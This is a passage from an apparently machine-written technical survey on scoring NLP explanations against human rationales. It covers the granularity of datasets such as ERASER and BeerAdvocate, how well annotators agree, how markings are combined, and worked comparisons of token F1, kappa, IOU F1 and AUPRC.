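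| Dataset | Class in Wang and colleagues | Average span (tokens) | Average sentence (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Word | 1.8 | – |
| CoS-E | Snippet | 7.4 | – |
| Movie Reviews | Snippet | 7.7 | 21 |
| MultiRC | Sentence | 21.5 | 20 |
| FEVER | Sentence | 31.3 | 27 |
| Evidence Inference | Snippet | 39.3 | 31 |
| BoolQ | Snippet | 110.2 | 20 |

Spans in the "snippet" class are not always between a word and a sentence in length. The class includes spans about a third as long as a sentence in Movie Reviews and more than five sentences long in BoolQ. It separates these datasets from those where annotators had to choose whole sentences, but not consistently, because annotators could also mark phrases in e-SNLI, which Wang and colleagues class as "word". They also class HateXplain as "word", while Wiegreffe and Marasović list its unit as phrases. Average span length is a better guide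 than these names when choosing a dataset for a model that selects text of a particular size.

### BeerAdvocate: marked by sentence, scored by word

BeerAdvocate contains about 1.5 million beer reviews, with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and taste. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to predict these ratings from a small selection of words. They tested the selected words against sentence-level labels, using 994 reviews in which Julian McAuley and colleagues had labeled each sentence with the aspects it covers.

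Lei and colleagues acknowledged that their model selects words while the annotations cover sentences. They measured precision, the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. For appearance, their best model reached 96% while selecting 14% of the words. An earlier type of model that gives each word an importance weight reached 81%.

This measure is generous because it counts every word in the right sentence as correct. If a model selected only "The plot is" from the Victor Hale review, its precision would be 100% against the sentence-level rationale and zero against the word-level one. The BeerAdvocate labels also record what a sentence is about, not whether it justifies the rating, so a sentence that describes a beer's color without judging it would still count as evidence for the appearance rating. The 96% therefore shows that the model mostly selected words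 from sentences on the right topic, but not that those words explain why the reviewer liked the beer.

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) also uses the dataset this way, reporting the precision of selected words against the sentence annotations. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) adds recall, the share of marked words that the model selected. Recall penalizes a model that selects only the most telling phrase.

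Wiegreffe and Marasović exclude BeerAdvocate from their review because it has been retracted. The retraction is a good reason to choose another dataset for new experiments, but BeerAdvocate appears often in older work on models that select words.

### Differences that may not come from granularity

Word-level and sentence-level datasets differ in their tasks and the length of their texts as well as in granularity, so granularity alone may not explain a difference in results between them. Carton and colleagues studied six datasets, four with word-level rationales and two with sentence-level ones. In three of the word-level datasets (WikiAttack, SST and Movie Reviews), the task is to classify a single text. In the sentence-level datasets, FEVER and MultiRC, a model has to relate a text to a claim or a question.

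The fourth word-level dataset, e-SNLI, also requires a model to relate two texts, but the two together have only 21 words, compared with about 320 in FEVER and MultiRC. Movie Reviews has long texts but a different task. No word-level dataset therefore resembles FEVER or MultiRC in both task and text length.

An experiment by Carton and colleagues shows how this could mislead. They removed words at random from human rationales and measured how a model's predictions changed. In the three datasets with single texts, the marked words were more redundant, so a model could lose some and still rely on the others. In FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI, the marked words depended more on one another. The task is a more likely cause of this difference than whether annotators marked words or sentences, because e-SNLI has word-level rationales but behaved like the sentence-level datasets. Without e-SNLI, the difference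 would have seemed to come from the type of marking.

Results also vary widely between datasets with the same granularity. DeYoung and colleagues trained the same kind of sentence-selecting model on FEVER and MultiRC. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the human rationales was 0.81 for FEVER and 0.41 for MultiRC.

A fairer comparison would use the same texts and labels at both the word and sentence level. Zhang and colleagues made this possible for Movie Reviews by extending each marked phrase to the full sentence around it. In the Victor Hale review, this would turn "dull" and "fall flat" into "The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat", exactly what the second annotator marked. Marked sentences cannot be converted back into phrases, because they do not show which words mattered. Extending the phrases also marks much more text. The original phrases cover about 9% of a review's tokens,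 while the extended rationales include roughly a quarter of its sentences. People asked to choose sentences from the start might well have chosen fewer.

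## How reliable the human markings are

If two people mark different words in the same review, no explanation can match both perfectly. Agreement between annotators therefore roughly indicates how high an explanation can reasonably score. People often agree much less about the evidence for a label than about the label itself.

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, asked 332 people to label ten film reviews and mark the words that supported their choice. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was close to 1 for the labels but only around 0.3 for the markings. Alpha works for any number of annotators and, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

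### Agreement in the ERASER datasets

The figures for ERASER are much higher. DeYoung and colleagues found "substantial or better" agreement in the six datasets they checked, but the comparison varied between datasets.

| Dataset | Markings compared | Texts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Existing rationale and a new one by the ERASER team | 24 | 0.85 |
| e-SNLI | Each of three annotators and their majority vote | 9,807 | 0.74 |
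| MultiRC | Existing rationale and a new one by the ERASER team | 99 | 0.73 |
| Movie Reviews, exhaustive | Each of two annotators and their majority vote | 96 | 0.71 |
| CoS-E | Existing rationale and a new one by the ERASER team | 100 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | Each of three annotators and their majority vote | 199 | 0.62 |

The highest agreement figure, for FEVER, is based on only 24 documents. It also comes from people who were building a benchmark from these rationales and knew what they usually looked like, so annotators unfamiliar with them might have agreed less.

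Comparing annotators with their own majority vote raises the measured agreement, because each annotator helps to decide the majority. In the Victor Hale review discussed earlier, the first annotator marked "dull", the second marked "dull" and "fall flat", and the third marked "plot is dull and the jokes fall flat". The average kappa between pairs of annotators is 0.36. But the majority vote is exactly what the second annotator marked, so that annotator's kappa with the majority is 1, and the average for all three is 0.64.

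Movie Reviews had two annotators, so a majority presumably means that both marked the token. Each annotator would then have marked every token in the majority vote. The reported figures fit this, since the annotators' average recall was 0.99. Their precision was 0.69, meaning that about three in ten of the tokens an annotator marked were missing from the majority vote.

Agreement was much lower, at 0.36, for the climate claims in Brandl and Eberle's study. Agreement for RaFoLa was 0.73, but this was calculated with a different measure, so it cannot be ranked against the others.

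### Why kappa is not comparable between words and sentences

The kappa values for FEVER and MultiRC, which have sentence-level markings, are not comparable with those for the word-level datasets. DeYoung and colleagues calculated agreement over tokens in every dataset, but someone who marks a sentence labels 20 or more tokens with one decision.

Suppose one person marks "dull" and "fall flat" in the Victor Hale review, and another marks "The plot is dull" and "jokes fall flat". They have found the same evidence and differ only in how much surrounding text they include, yet their kappa is 0.52. If they had marked whole sentences, both would probably have chosen the middle one, and their kappa would have been 1.

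Measuring agreement by sentence can also exaggerate a disagreement. If the second person added "I left before the end" to their choices, that one choice would lower kappa from 1 to 0.60.

Counting tokens also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 24 FEVER documents are of average length, they contain nearly 8,000 tokens but only about 290 sentences, so the annotators made about 290 choices. To compare word-level and sentence-level agreement fairly, researchers would need people to mark the same texts both ways.

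### How instructions and tools change what people mark

Sullivan and colleagues gave six groups different instructions. For example, they told one group to select "the most important words and phrases" and another to select "ALL words and phrases" that suggested the label. The wording had little effect on how much participants marked. The typical participant in each group marked between 9% and 13% of the words, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

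The differences between individuals were much larger. Among people given the same instruction, a quarter marked less than 9% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18%.

The annotation tool affected the markings more than the wording of the instructions did. Most participants could drag the mouse across a phrase to mark it, and they typically marked 14% of the text. Those who had to click each word separately typically marked 6%. In one review, everyone in both groups marked "worst" in "worst movie I have seen", but half of those who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with 3 of the 18 who could only click. A third group also had to click but was asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". Its members agreed with each other somewhat more than the other clicking group did (alpha of 0.38 compared with 0.29).

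Most datasets with several markings per text have three, which may be too few. Sullivan and colleagues counted how often people chose each word under one instruction and compared this with the counts under another. The correlation was above 0.9 with 18 people per instruction, but about 0.6 with three people chosen at random. Much of what looks like a property of a small dataset may therefore come from the particular few people who annotated it. But the study covered only ten hand-picked reviews and one task, so these numbers may not hold for other kinds of text.

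### Chiang and Lee's experiment

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested whether the instructions given to annotators can change which explanation method appears best. They selected 100 texts from SST-2, the positive/negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and 100 questions from CoS-E, all with labels that were correct and easy to see. Three crowd workers, who knew the label, marked each text under each set of instructions.

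Chiang and Lee had difficulty finding competent workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website that records what share of a worker's past tasks employers have approved. Among workers with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E markings were empty, although the instructions warned that empty markings would be rejected. A threshold of 95% removed most of these, but some workers still marked only the first word or picked words apparently at random. Even workers with the website's highest qualification sometimes did this. Chiang and Lee eventually ran a trial task and picked reliable workers by hand.

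Few datasets report this kind of screening. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that one incorrect written explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys", appears for 529 questions in CoS-E, probably because of a single worker. Workers had to mark words before writing an explanation, so this worker's markings are suspect too.

The selected workers received one of seven instructions. Four were vague, asking for either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label. The last two combined a vague instruction with four examples of either short or long markings.

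Chiang and Lee then trained a classifier and applied five explanation methods to it:

- Gradient measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation.
- Smooth Gradient averages this over slightly altered copies of the text.
- Integrated Gradients adds it up while moving from a blank input to the real one.
- Occlusion hides one word at a time and measures the effect.
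- LIME removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results.

They took the highest-scoring words from each method, as many as the three workers had marked on average. They then calculated kappa between these words and each worker's markings, and kept the highest of the three values. The table shows the results for SST-2.

| Instruction | Share marked | Gradient | Smooth Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
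|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing it lowers confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Words, critical | 29% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parts, support | 32% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Words, support | 36% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Short examples | 36% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Parts, critical | 38% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
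| Long examples | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

People marked more than twice as much text after seeing long examples as they did with the removal test. Integrated Gradients came first under the removal test, with a kappa of 0.47, but fell to 0.34 with the long examples, well behind the other two gradient methods. Its score drops almost steadily as the share of marked words rises, possibly because it ranks the few most obvious words well and the rest of the phrase badly.

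A researcher with only one of these sets of markings could therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion about which method people find most plausible. But Chiang and Lee did not report margins of error, and with 100 texts a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 may be chance. Occlusion and LIME scored below all three gradient methods under every instruction, so part of the ranking was stable.

The removal test produced the highest agreement between workers on SST-2, while the examples did not improve agreement. This is compatible with Sullivan and colleagues' finding that wording hardly matters, because their instructions were all fairly general. Chiang and Lee also found no consistent difference between "words" and "parts". Workers seem to mark text differently when they are given a concrete test, but not when the instructions only replace "important" with a synonym.

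Workers agreed more on CoS-E than on SST-2 under all the instructions, and most of the agreement patterns from SST-2 did not appear. Chiang and Lee suggest that CoS-E's shorter texts give workers less to disagree about, and that people differ less in common sense than in their taste in films. The explanation methods' scores also followed a different pattern from those on SST-2, possibly because the classifier was not very good at the CoS-E task.

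### Incomplete markings

Incomplete human markings lower the scores of correct explanations, because relevant text that was left unmarked counts as an error. In the validation part of Movie Reviews, the original markings cover 7% of the text and the exhaustive markings cover 19%. If an explanation selects exactly the exhaustively marked text, and that text includes all the original markings, its recall against the original markings is perfect but its precision is only 39%. Its token F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, is then 0.56. For the trial reports in Evidence Inference, where exhaustive marking raised the share of marked text from 1.4% to 4.5%, the same calculation gives 0.47.

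When the reference is exhaustive, an explanation that selects just enough evidence to support the label loses recall. It therefore makes sense to look at precision and recall separately. Low precision is weak evidence of a poor explanation if the reference is incomplete, as is low recall if the model was designed to select as few words as possible.

The gap between 7% and 19% may not be entirely due to the instructions. The two sets had different annotators and different reviews, and Sullivan and colleagues found almost as large a gap between individuals who had the same instruction. Their participants also marked no more than usual when asked for "ALL" the evidence, so asking people to mark everything is probably not enough to make their markings exhaustive. Researchers can check whether markings are exhaustive by having a second person look for evidence that the first one missed.

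Such a check would also help settle the dispute over whether the markings in FEVER and e-SNLI cover all the valid evidence. Carton and colleagues doubt that they do in FEVER, Wiegreffe and Marasović reject the claim for e-SNLI, and the annotation rules of both datasets support these views. Anyone who uses these datasets should expect a model to lose some precision for selecting valid evidence that nobody marked.

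### Labels that no marking can justify

Annotators cannot highlight the evidence for a label like "no attack", because it rests on the absence of an insult. If they mark nothing, every word that a model selects counts as an error, and recall is undefined.

The problem with neutral pairs in e-SNLI is harder to notice because these pairs do have markings. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a premise about a shirtless man in white shorts and the hypothesis "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk." The annotator marked "man" and "running on the sidewalk". These words show which claim is in doubt, but the pair is neutral because the premise gives no information about running. Someone who saw only the marked words could not infer the label. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the markings for neutral pairs were only a step towards the written explanations, where annotators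 could state what is missing.

Annotation tools that require a marking for every text can hide the fact that some texts contain no words that support their label. Sullivan and colleagues required annotators to mark at least one word, as did Chiang and Lee. This is reasonable for clearly positive or negative reviews, but for a label like "no attack" it would produce markings that look like evidence but aren't.

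The usual solution is to leave such labels out. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, excluded texts with neutral sentiment for this reason, but still let annotators choose "neutral" so that nobody had to justify a sentiment they did not see. The scores apply only to the labels that people can justify. A good score on hateful posts, for instance, does not show why a classifier considers other posts harmless.

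Wiegreffe and Marasović also mention tasks that people struggle to explain even after training, such as detecting deception or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. The text may contain evidence in these cases, but human markings may not reliably show where it is.

### Combining markings when people disagree

Markings are usually combined by union, majority vote or intersection. The intersection is the strictest and can easily be empty. If the first annotator of the Victor Hale review had marked "left before the end" instead of "dull", the three annotators would have had no word in common. The majority vote would still contain "dull" and "fall flat".

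How the human markings are combined also affects models that learn from them. In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification* (2026), Tsukamoto and Li trained the same kind of classifier on each combined version of the HateXplain markings and compared the words it selected with the three human markings.

| Markings used in training | Accuracy of labels | Token F1 |
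|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 68.5% | 0.53 |
| Majority vote | 68.4% | 0.56 |
| Union | 67.6% | 0.58 |
| Average | 69.7% | 0.45 |

The average gives each word a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.67 if two of the three people marked it. It led to the most accurate labels but the least plausible explanations. Tsukamoto and Li trained each model only once, so the accuracy differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance. The gap in token F1 between the average and the union is less likely to be.

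An evaluation can use different versions of the markings for precision and recall. The union is a sensible reference for precision, because selecting a word that nobody marked is a clearer error than selecting a word that one person marked. The intersection or the majority vote is more suitable for recall, because missing a word that everyone marked is a clearer error than missing a word that only one person marked.

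Disagreement between annotators can also show that they reason differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a dataset of legal documents whose creators used the markings to identify two groups of annotators, one with "holistic" and one with "bare-minimum" reasoning. Combining the two groups' markings would produce a reference that reflects neither way of reasoning.

People may also see evidence for both labels. The phrase "not very interesting" supports a negative label, for example, even though the word "interesting" on its own suggests a positive one. Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to mark words that supported the label they had rejected, and the typical participant marked about 4% of the text. Most of these participants marked at least one word for each label. An ordinary reference leaves out the evidence against the label, so a method that gives high scores to every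 word that influenced the classifier in either direction will lose points for words that people also noticed.

### Differences between groups of people

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues studied whether markings differ between demographic groups. They recruited Black, Latino and white annotators and split each group into people under 36 and people over 37. Each of the six groups marked each text once. The texts were sentences from SST-2, customer reviews and other sentences from the DynaSent dataset, and questions from CoS-E. Annotators chose the label themselves before marking the evidence.

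The researchers compared markings only when all six groups had chosen the same label, which happened for 152 of 263 SST-2 sentences and 161 of 500 CoS-E questions. Even in these easier cases, token F1 between two groups was just 0.52 to 0.64 for SST-2 and 0.41 to 0.52 for CoS-E. Younger Black annotators tended to agree least with the others on sentiment, and white annotators agreed most, on average, with the other groups.

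The researchers then extracted explanations from 16 language models and found that the explanations generally matched the markings of older and white annotators best. On the sentiment texts, they matched the older annotators of each ethnic group better than the younger ones, except for white annotators on SST-2. There were no large differences between groups on CoS-E. A model that labels texts equally well for everyone may therefore still rely on evidence that some groups find more convincing than others do.

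The effect is modest, however. Token F1 differed by about 0.05 on average between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, and the models' average score was 0.29. Each group also marked each text only once, so we cannot tell from the study how much two people from the same group would have differed. Given the large individual differences that Sullivan and colleagues found, people from the same group may have differed almost as much as people from different groups.

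A dataset's few annotators may come from similar backgrounds, in which case a plausibility score measures agreement with that group. Users cannot tell when this happens because most datasets do not include information about the annotators.

### References written by language models

Because human markings are expensive, some researchers now use a language model to generate markings instead. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) needed markings for SST-2 and for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, to train a small network that predicts which words people would mark.

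Mihaila first asked four language models to mark posts from HateXplain and compared the results with the human markings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but the paper does not give its score. Mihaila then refined the instructions for SST-2 and CoLA using 30 human-marked examples from each. On SST-2, the best of seven versions had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77, so about four in ten of the words Claude marked were not in the human reference. Precision and recall were higher on CoLA, at 0.85 and 0.92, probably because a grammatical error is easier to locate than the source of an opinion. Claude then marked about 6,000 SST-2 sentences and 2,400 CoLA sentences for training, and Mihaila kept only those that Claude had also labelled correctly.

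These markings were at least useful for training. A network trained only on the SST-2 and CoLA markings reached a token F1 of 0.47 against the human markings in HateXplain, compared with 0.40 for the best of 13 established explanation methods.

Using such markings as a reference is riskier, and it is unclear how far Mihaila did so. According to the main text, two people independently annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets. According to the appendix, two people verified markings that a language model had written. This matters because people who check a proposed marking may accept choices they would not have made themselves. Such checking could also explain why the two people agreed so well on SST-2, with an alpha of 0.84, compared with about 0.3 for the longer film reviews in the study by Sullivan and colleagues.

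Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure in *LIME-LLM* and described it in the same two ways. Their explanation method uses Claude to rewrite parts of a text, then measures how the classifier's prediction changes. They used markings written by Claude to help develop the method's instructions, then tested it on 50 texts from each of the three datasets. If the SST-2 and CoLA reference markings also began as Claude's suggestions, the method may have an advantage over methods that do not use Claude.

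HateXplain provides a partial check because its references come from people. LIME-LLM still ranked the marked words in this dataset better than Integrated Gradients, a strong competitor, did. It scored 0.63 against 0.58, where random ranking scores 0.5. The two methods were about equal on a second measure. LIME-LLM's advantage is therefore unlikely to come entirely from the references.

Calibrating on HateXplain shows only that a model can imitate one group of annotators on one task. The model may still mark sentiment or grammar differently from people, or fail to reproduce the variety of their markings. Current models may come closer to human markings than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. To find out, researchers would need to have people mark a sample of the test texts without seeing the model's suggestions, then compare their markings with the model's.

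### What markings cost

In the study by Sullivan and colleagues, people took about 2.5 times as long to label a review and mark the evidence as to only label it, and 3.8 times as long when they marked the evidence for both sides. The table shows the time and pay for one person to mark one text. The first row is from Chiang and Lee, who estimated the time in advance, and the others are from DeYoung and colleagues.

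| Text | Length | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence or question (SST-2, CoS-E) | Usually under 30 tokens | 30 to 40 seconds | $0.08 |
| Film review | 774 tokens on average | 5 minutes | About $0.70 |
| Wikipedia article (BoolQ) | 800 to 1,500 tokens | 21 minutes | $1.50 |
| Clinical trial report | 4,761 tokens on average | 31 minutes | $13 |

Annotators took four times as long on the Wikipedia articles as on the film reviews, although many of the articles were not much longer than the reviews. DeYoung and colleagues had not expected this and acknowledge that the pay was unintentionally low, at little more than $4 an hour.

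The trial reports were expensive to mark, partly because the work required medical professionals. DeYoung and colleagues assumed that experts would agree, so they had each report marked only once. Marking 125 reports cost about $1,600. For the same money, five experts could each have marked the same 25 reports, which would have made the test set smaller but shown whether the experts agreed.

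## Scoring an explanation against the human marking

Most studies of plausibility use token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed for ERASER. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, still includes all three. Some researchers use Cohen's kappa instead. Which of two explanations scores better can depend on the measure, as a small example shows.

Suppose a text has five sentences of 20 tokens each. One annotator marked words: a four-word phrase in sentence 2 and a two-word phrase in sentence 4. Another marked whole sentences and chose sentences 2 and 4. Two models then explain the label:

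- Explanation A selects six words. Three are consecutive words from the marked phrase in sentence 2, and one is from the phrase in sentence 4. The other two are isolated words elsewhere in sentence 2.
- Explanation B selects all of sentences 2 and 4.

### Token precision, recall and F1

Token F1 combines precision and recall, and stays close to the lower of the two:

- precision = tokens in both ÷ tokens selected
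- recall = tokens in both ÷ tokens in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Four of A's six words are in the word reference, which also has six words, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

| Token F1 | Word reference | Sentence reference |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A (words) | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Explanation B (sentences) | 0.26 | 1.00 |

B contains every word that the first annotator marked, but 34 of its 40 tokens are unmarked, so its recall is 1.00 and its precision 0.15. Against the sentence reference, A's precision is 1.00 because all its words come from the marked sentences, but its recall is 0.15 because they make up only 6 of the 40 marked tokens. Both low scores come from the mismatch in granularity, and F1 alone does not show whether the explanation is finer or coarser than the reference.

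Token F1 gives an explanation credit only for selecting the same words in the same positions as the human marking. Position matters in an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie", where only the second "great" is part of the evidence for a negative label. In other tasks, position matters less. If the label is that a review concerns a book, "a well-written novel" and "an engaging book" are equally good evidence, but an explanation that selects one scores zero against a reference that contains only the other. For such cases, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring similarity in meaning.

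Another remedy is to use several references for each text. Wang and colleagues had annotators sort the marked words into sets, each sufficient to support the label, and scored an explanation against the set it matched best. Their English sentiment texts have 2.1 sets on average. In "A great cast and a great script", an explanation could get a perfect score by selecting either "great", but would get only 0.67 by selecting both, so this method suits explanations that are meant to be short.

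### Cohen's kappa

Token F1 makes no allowance for luck. If people marked half of a text and an explanation selects half of it at random, the expected F1 is about 0.5. If both shares are 6%, it is about 0.06. Brandl and Eberle chose kappa for this reason. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

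Observed agreement includes the tokens that both sides leave out. A and the word reference share 4 selected tokens and 92 unselected ones, so they agree on 96% of the text. Each selects 6% of the tokens and leaves out 94%, so by chance they would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 89%. This gives A a kappa of about 0.65, compared with 0.17 for B.

The raw agreement of 96% looks impressive, but an explanation that selected nothing would reach 94%. Its kappa would be zero.

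The correction matters most when people marked a large share of the text. When they marked very little, kappa is almost the same as token F1. If the example had another 900 tokens, none of them marked or selected, A's kappa would rise to 0.66 while its F1 would stay at 0.67.

Kappa also needs a fixed list of units to compare. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a comparison of language models with human annotators, rejects kappa because annotators can mark any number of spans anywhere in a text. Counting tokens avoids this problem because all annotators work from the same tokens.

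### Measures that match spans

IOU F1 compares spans by their intersection over union (IOU), which is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in either. In ERASER, a selected span counts as a match if its IOU with any reference span is above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected spans that match, and recall is the share of reference spans that have a match. DeYoung and colleagues wanted to give credit for near misses because an extra token prevents an exact match but rarely changes the meaning.

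B scores zero against the word reference. Its first sentence has an IOU of 4/20, or 0.2, with the phrase it contains, and its second has an IOU of 2/20, or 0.1. A's three-word span has an IOU of 0.75 with the four-word phrase, so it matches. Its single word from the two-word phrase has an IOU of 0.5, which is not a match because the IOU must be above 0.5. One of A's four spans therefore matches one of the two reference spans, giving A an IOU F1 of 0.33.

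If A had selected the first, second and fourth words of the longer phrase instead of three in a row, it would have no matching span, so its IOU F1 would be zero, although its token F1 would still be 0.67.

Researchers also use the name for different calculations. Wang and colleagues compare all the selected tokens in a text with all the marked ones, and count the text as a match if the IOU is at least 0.5. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use no threshold. For precision, they find each selected span's highest IOU with any marked span and average these values over the selected spans. For recall, they find each marked span's highest IOU with any selected span and average over the marked spans.

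| Measure, against the word reference | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| IOU F1, match above 0.5 (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0 |
| IOU F1, match at 0.5 or above | 0.67 | 0 |
| IOU F1, whole text as one unit (Wang and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0 |
| IOU F1, no threshold (Brinner and Zarrieß) | 0.42 | 0.15 |

A paper could report any of the last four rows as "IOU F1". The difference between "above 0.5" and "at least 0.5" matters for short spans, where an IOU of exactly one half is common. In e-SNLI, where the average span is under two tokens, IOU F1 nearly requires an exact match. Wang and colleagues consider their version too coarse for word-level rationales, since most of the overlaps they measured were below 0.5.

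The threshold matters for longer spans too. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) measured how well annotators agreed when they marked arguments in contributions to citizen consultations. F1 was 0.72 when half of each span had to overlap and 0.42 when the spans had to be identical.

Span matching can still distinguish between explanations that have similar token scores. Brinner and Zarrieß compared two explanation methods on Movie Reviews: Shapley value sampling, which scores words separately, and MaRC, which favors longer runs of words. Token F1 was 0.43 for Shapley and 0.42 for MaRC, but on the span measure without a threshold, Shapley got 0.02 and MaRC 0.12. Shapley selected about as many of the marked words, but its selection was scattered, which a reader would probably find harder to follow.

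Some measures of agreement between annotators compare spans and correct for chance. The gamma measure, as James describes it, finds the best alignment between two people's spans, counts differences in position and label, and corrects for chance. *LLMs as Span Annotators* uses gamma alongside an F1 that gives partial credit for overlap. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha that compares segments over the whole text, and an F1 for matched spans. Converting the spans to sentences hardly changed alpha but raised F1 for three types of passage, so some of the disagreement was about where a passage began and ended.

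An explanation could replace one annotator in these calculations. But James warns that gamma and span F1 have no standard scale, because they depend on the granularity and on how much mismatch the researcher tolerates. They are more useful for comparing two explanations of the same texts than for deciding whether one explanation is good.

### AUPRC for soft scores

Soft scores need a cut-off before they give a selection of tokens to compare with the reference. AUPRC avoids choosing one by starting with the highest-scoring token, adding the others in descending order of score, and computing precision and recall at each step. The metric is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

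A common way to calculate average precision is to average the precision at the rank of each marked token. Suppose annotators marked two tokens, and an explanation ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so the score is 0.75. It would be 1 if both tokens ranked above all the unmarked ones.

AUPRC depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words. An explanation that gives "dull" 0.90 and every other word 0.01 can have the same AUPRC as one that gives "dull" 0.51 and the others 0.50, although a user would see one clear highlight in the first and nearly even shading in the second.

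AUPRC and the F1 measures can give opposite results. Muscato and colleagues trained the same kind of hate speech classifier on different versions of the HateXplain markings, with one random seed each.

| Markings used in training | Token F1 | IOU F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Union | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The union scores far better on IOU F1, the majority vote scores far better on AUPRC, and the two score about the same on token F1. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could mislead its readers.

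### Cutting soft scores to the top k

To calculate token F1 from soft scores, researchers usually keep only the k highest-scoring tokens, which loses information. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of "okay" with a score of 0.4 and "fine" with 0.6. A cut-off between them turns these scores into 0 and 1, as if "okay" had contributed nothing.

The choice of k also limits the score. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, though for their faithfulness measures and not for plausibility. Suppose people marked 2 tokens in one text and 10 in another, so k is 6. Because k is fixed, even a method that ranks every marked token above every unmarked one has a precision of only 2/6 on the first text and a recall of only 6/10 on the second. Its F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.75, an average of 0.63.

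Wang and colleagues multiply the length of each text by the average share that people marked. This helps if people mark more in longer texts, but not if the amount of evidence varies between texts of the same length.

Brinner and Zarrieß report one set of scores with k equal to the number of marked tokens in each text. Precision, recall and F1 are then identical, and a perfect ranking scores 1. This tests how well a method ranks words but not whether it can decide how many to show, which it must do for a new text with no human marking. Setting k this way also gives soft scoring an advantage over hard selection, where the model has to choose how many tokens to select.

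They also report the average F1 over 19 cut-offs, from 5% to 95% of the text. This avoids favoring one length, but most of the cut-offs are far from the amount that people mark. In the example with five sentences, even a perfect ranking of the six marked words would average only 0.30, so comparing this average with an F1 from a single cut-off is not very informative.

### Converting between words and sentences

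To compare a word-level explanation with a sentence-level reference, researchers can replace each selected word with the sentence that contains it. Explanation A then becomes sentences 2 and 4, and its F1 rises from 0.26 to 1.00.

However, an explanation consisting of one "the" from each of these sentences would also get 1.00, because the conversion discards the choice of words, which is what a word-level explanation is supposed to provide. A single stray word can also lower the score considerably. If one of A's words were in sentence 3, the conversion would add 20 unmarked tokens and F1 would fall to 0.80. If an explanation had six words spread over all five sentences, the conversion would expand it to the whole text, with an F1 of 0.57.

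With soft scores, a researcher could instead rank sentences by the total or average score of their words. Totals favor long sentences, while averages favor short ones that contain a single strong word. Neither is clearly right, and the choice can change which sentences rank highest.

Converting sentence scores to word scores gives every word the score of its sentence, so "the" scores as high as "dull". Such filler counts as correct against a sentence reference but lowers precision against a word reference. Keeping only the top k words does not help, because if B's 40 words all have the same score and k is 6, the choice among them is arbitrary. Choosing at random gives an average F1 of 0.15, and a program that breaks ties by position would return the first six words of sentence 2.

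It is often more informative to leave the explanation and the reference at their original levels and report only the measure that the mismatch does not distort. For a word-level explanation and a sentence-level reference, this is precision, which is perfect for A because all its words come from marked sentences. For a sentence-level explanation and a word-level reference, it is recall, which is perfect for B because its sentences contain all the marked words. Either measure should be reported with the share of text selected, because an explanation that selects everything also has perfect recall. B selected 40% of the text and A selected 6%.

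### Chance levels

DeYoung and colleagues also calculated the AUPRC for random token scores. The table shows the results beside the share of text that people marked. The shares are for the training data, except for Movie Reviews, which uses the exhaustive validation markings.

| Dataset | Share marked | AUPRC of random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 1.3% | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 7% | 0.074 |
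| MultiRC | 17% | 0.186 |
| FEVER | 20% | 0.244 |
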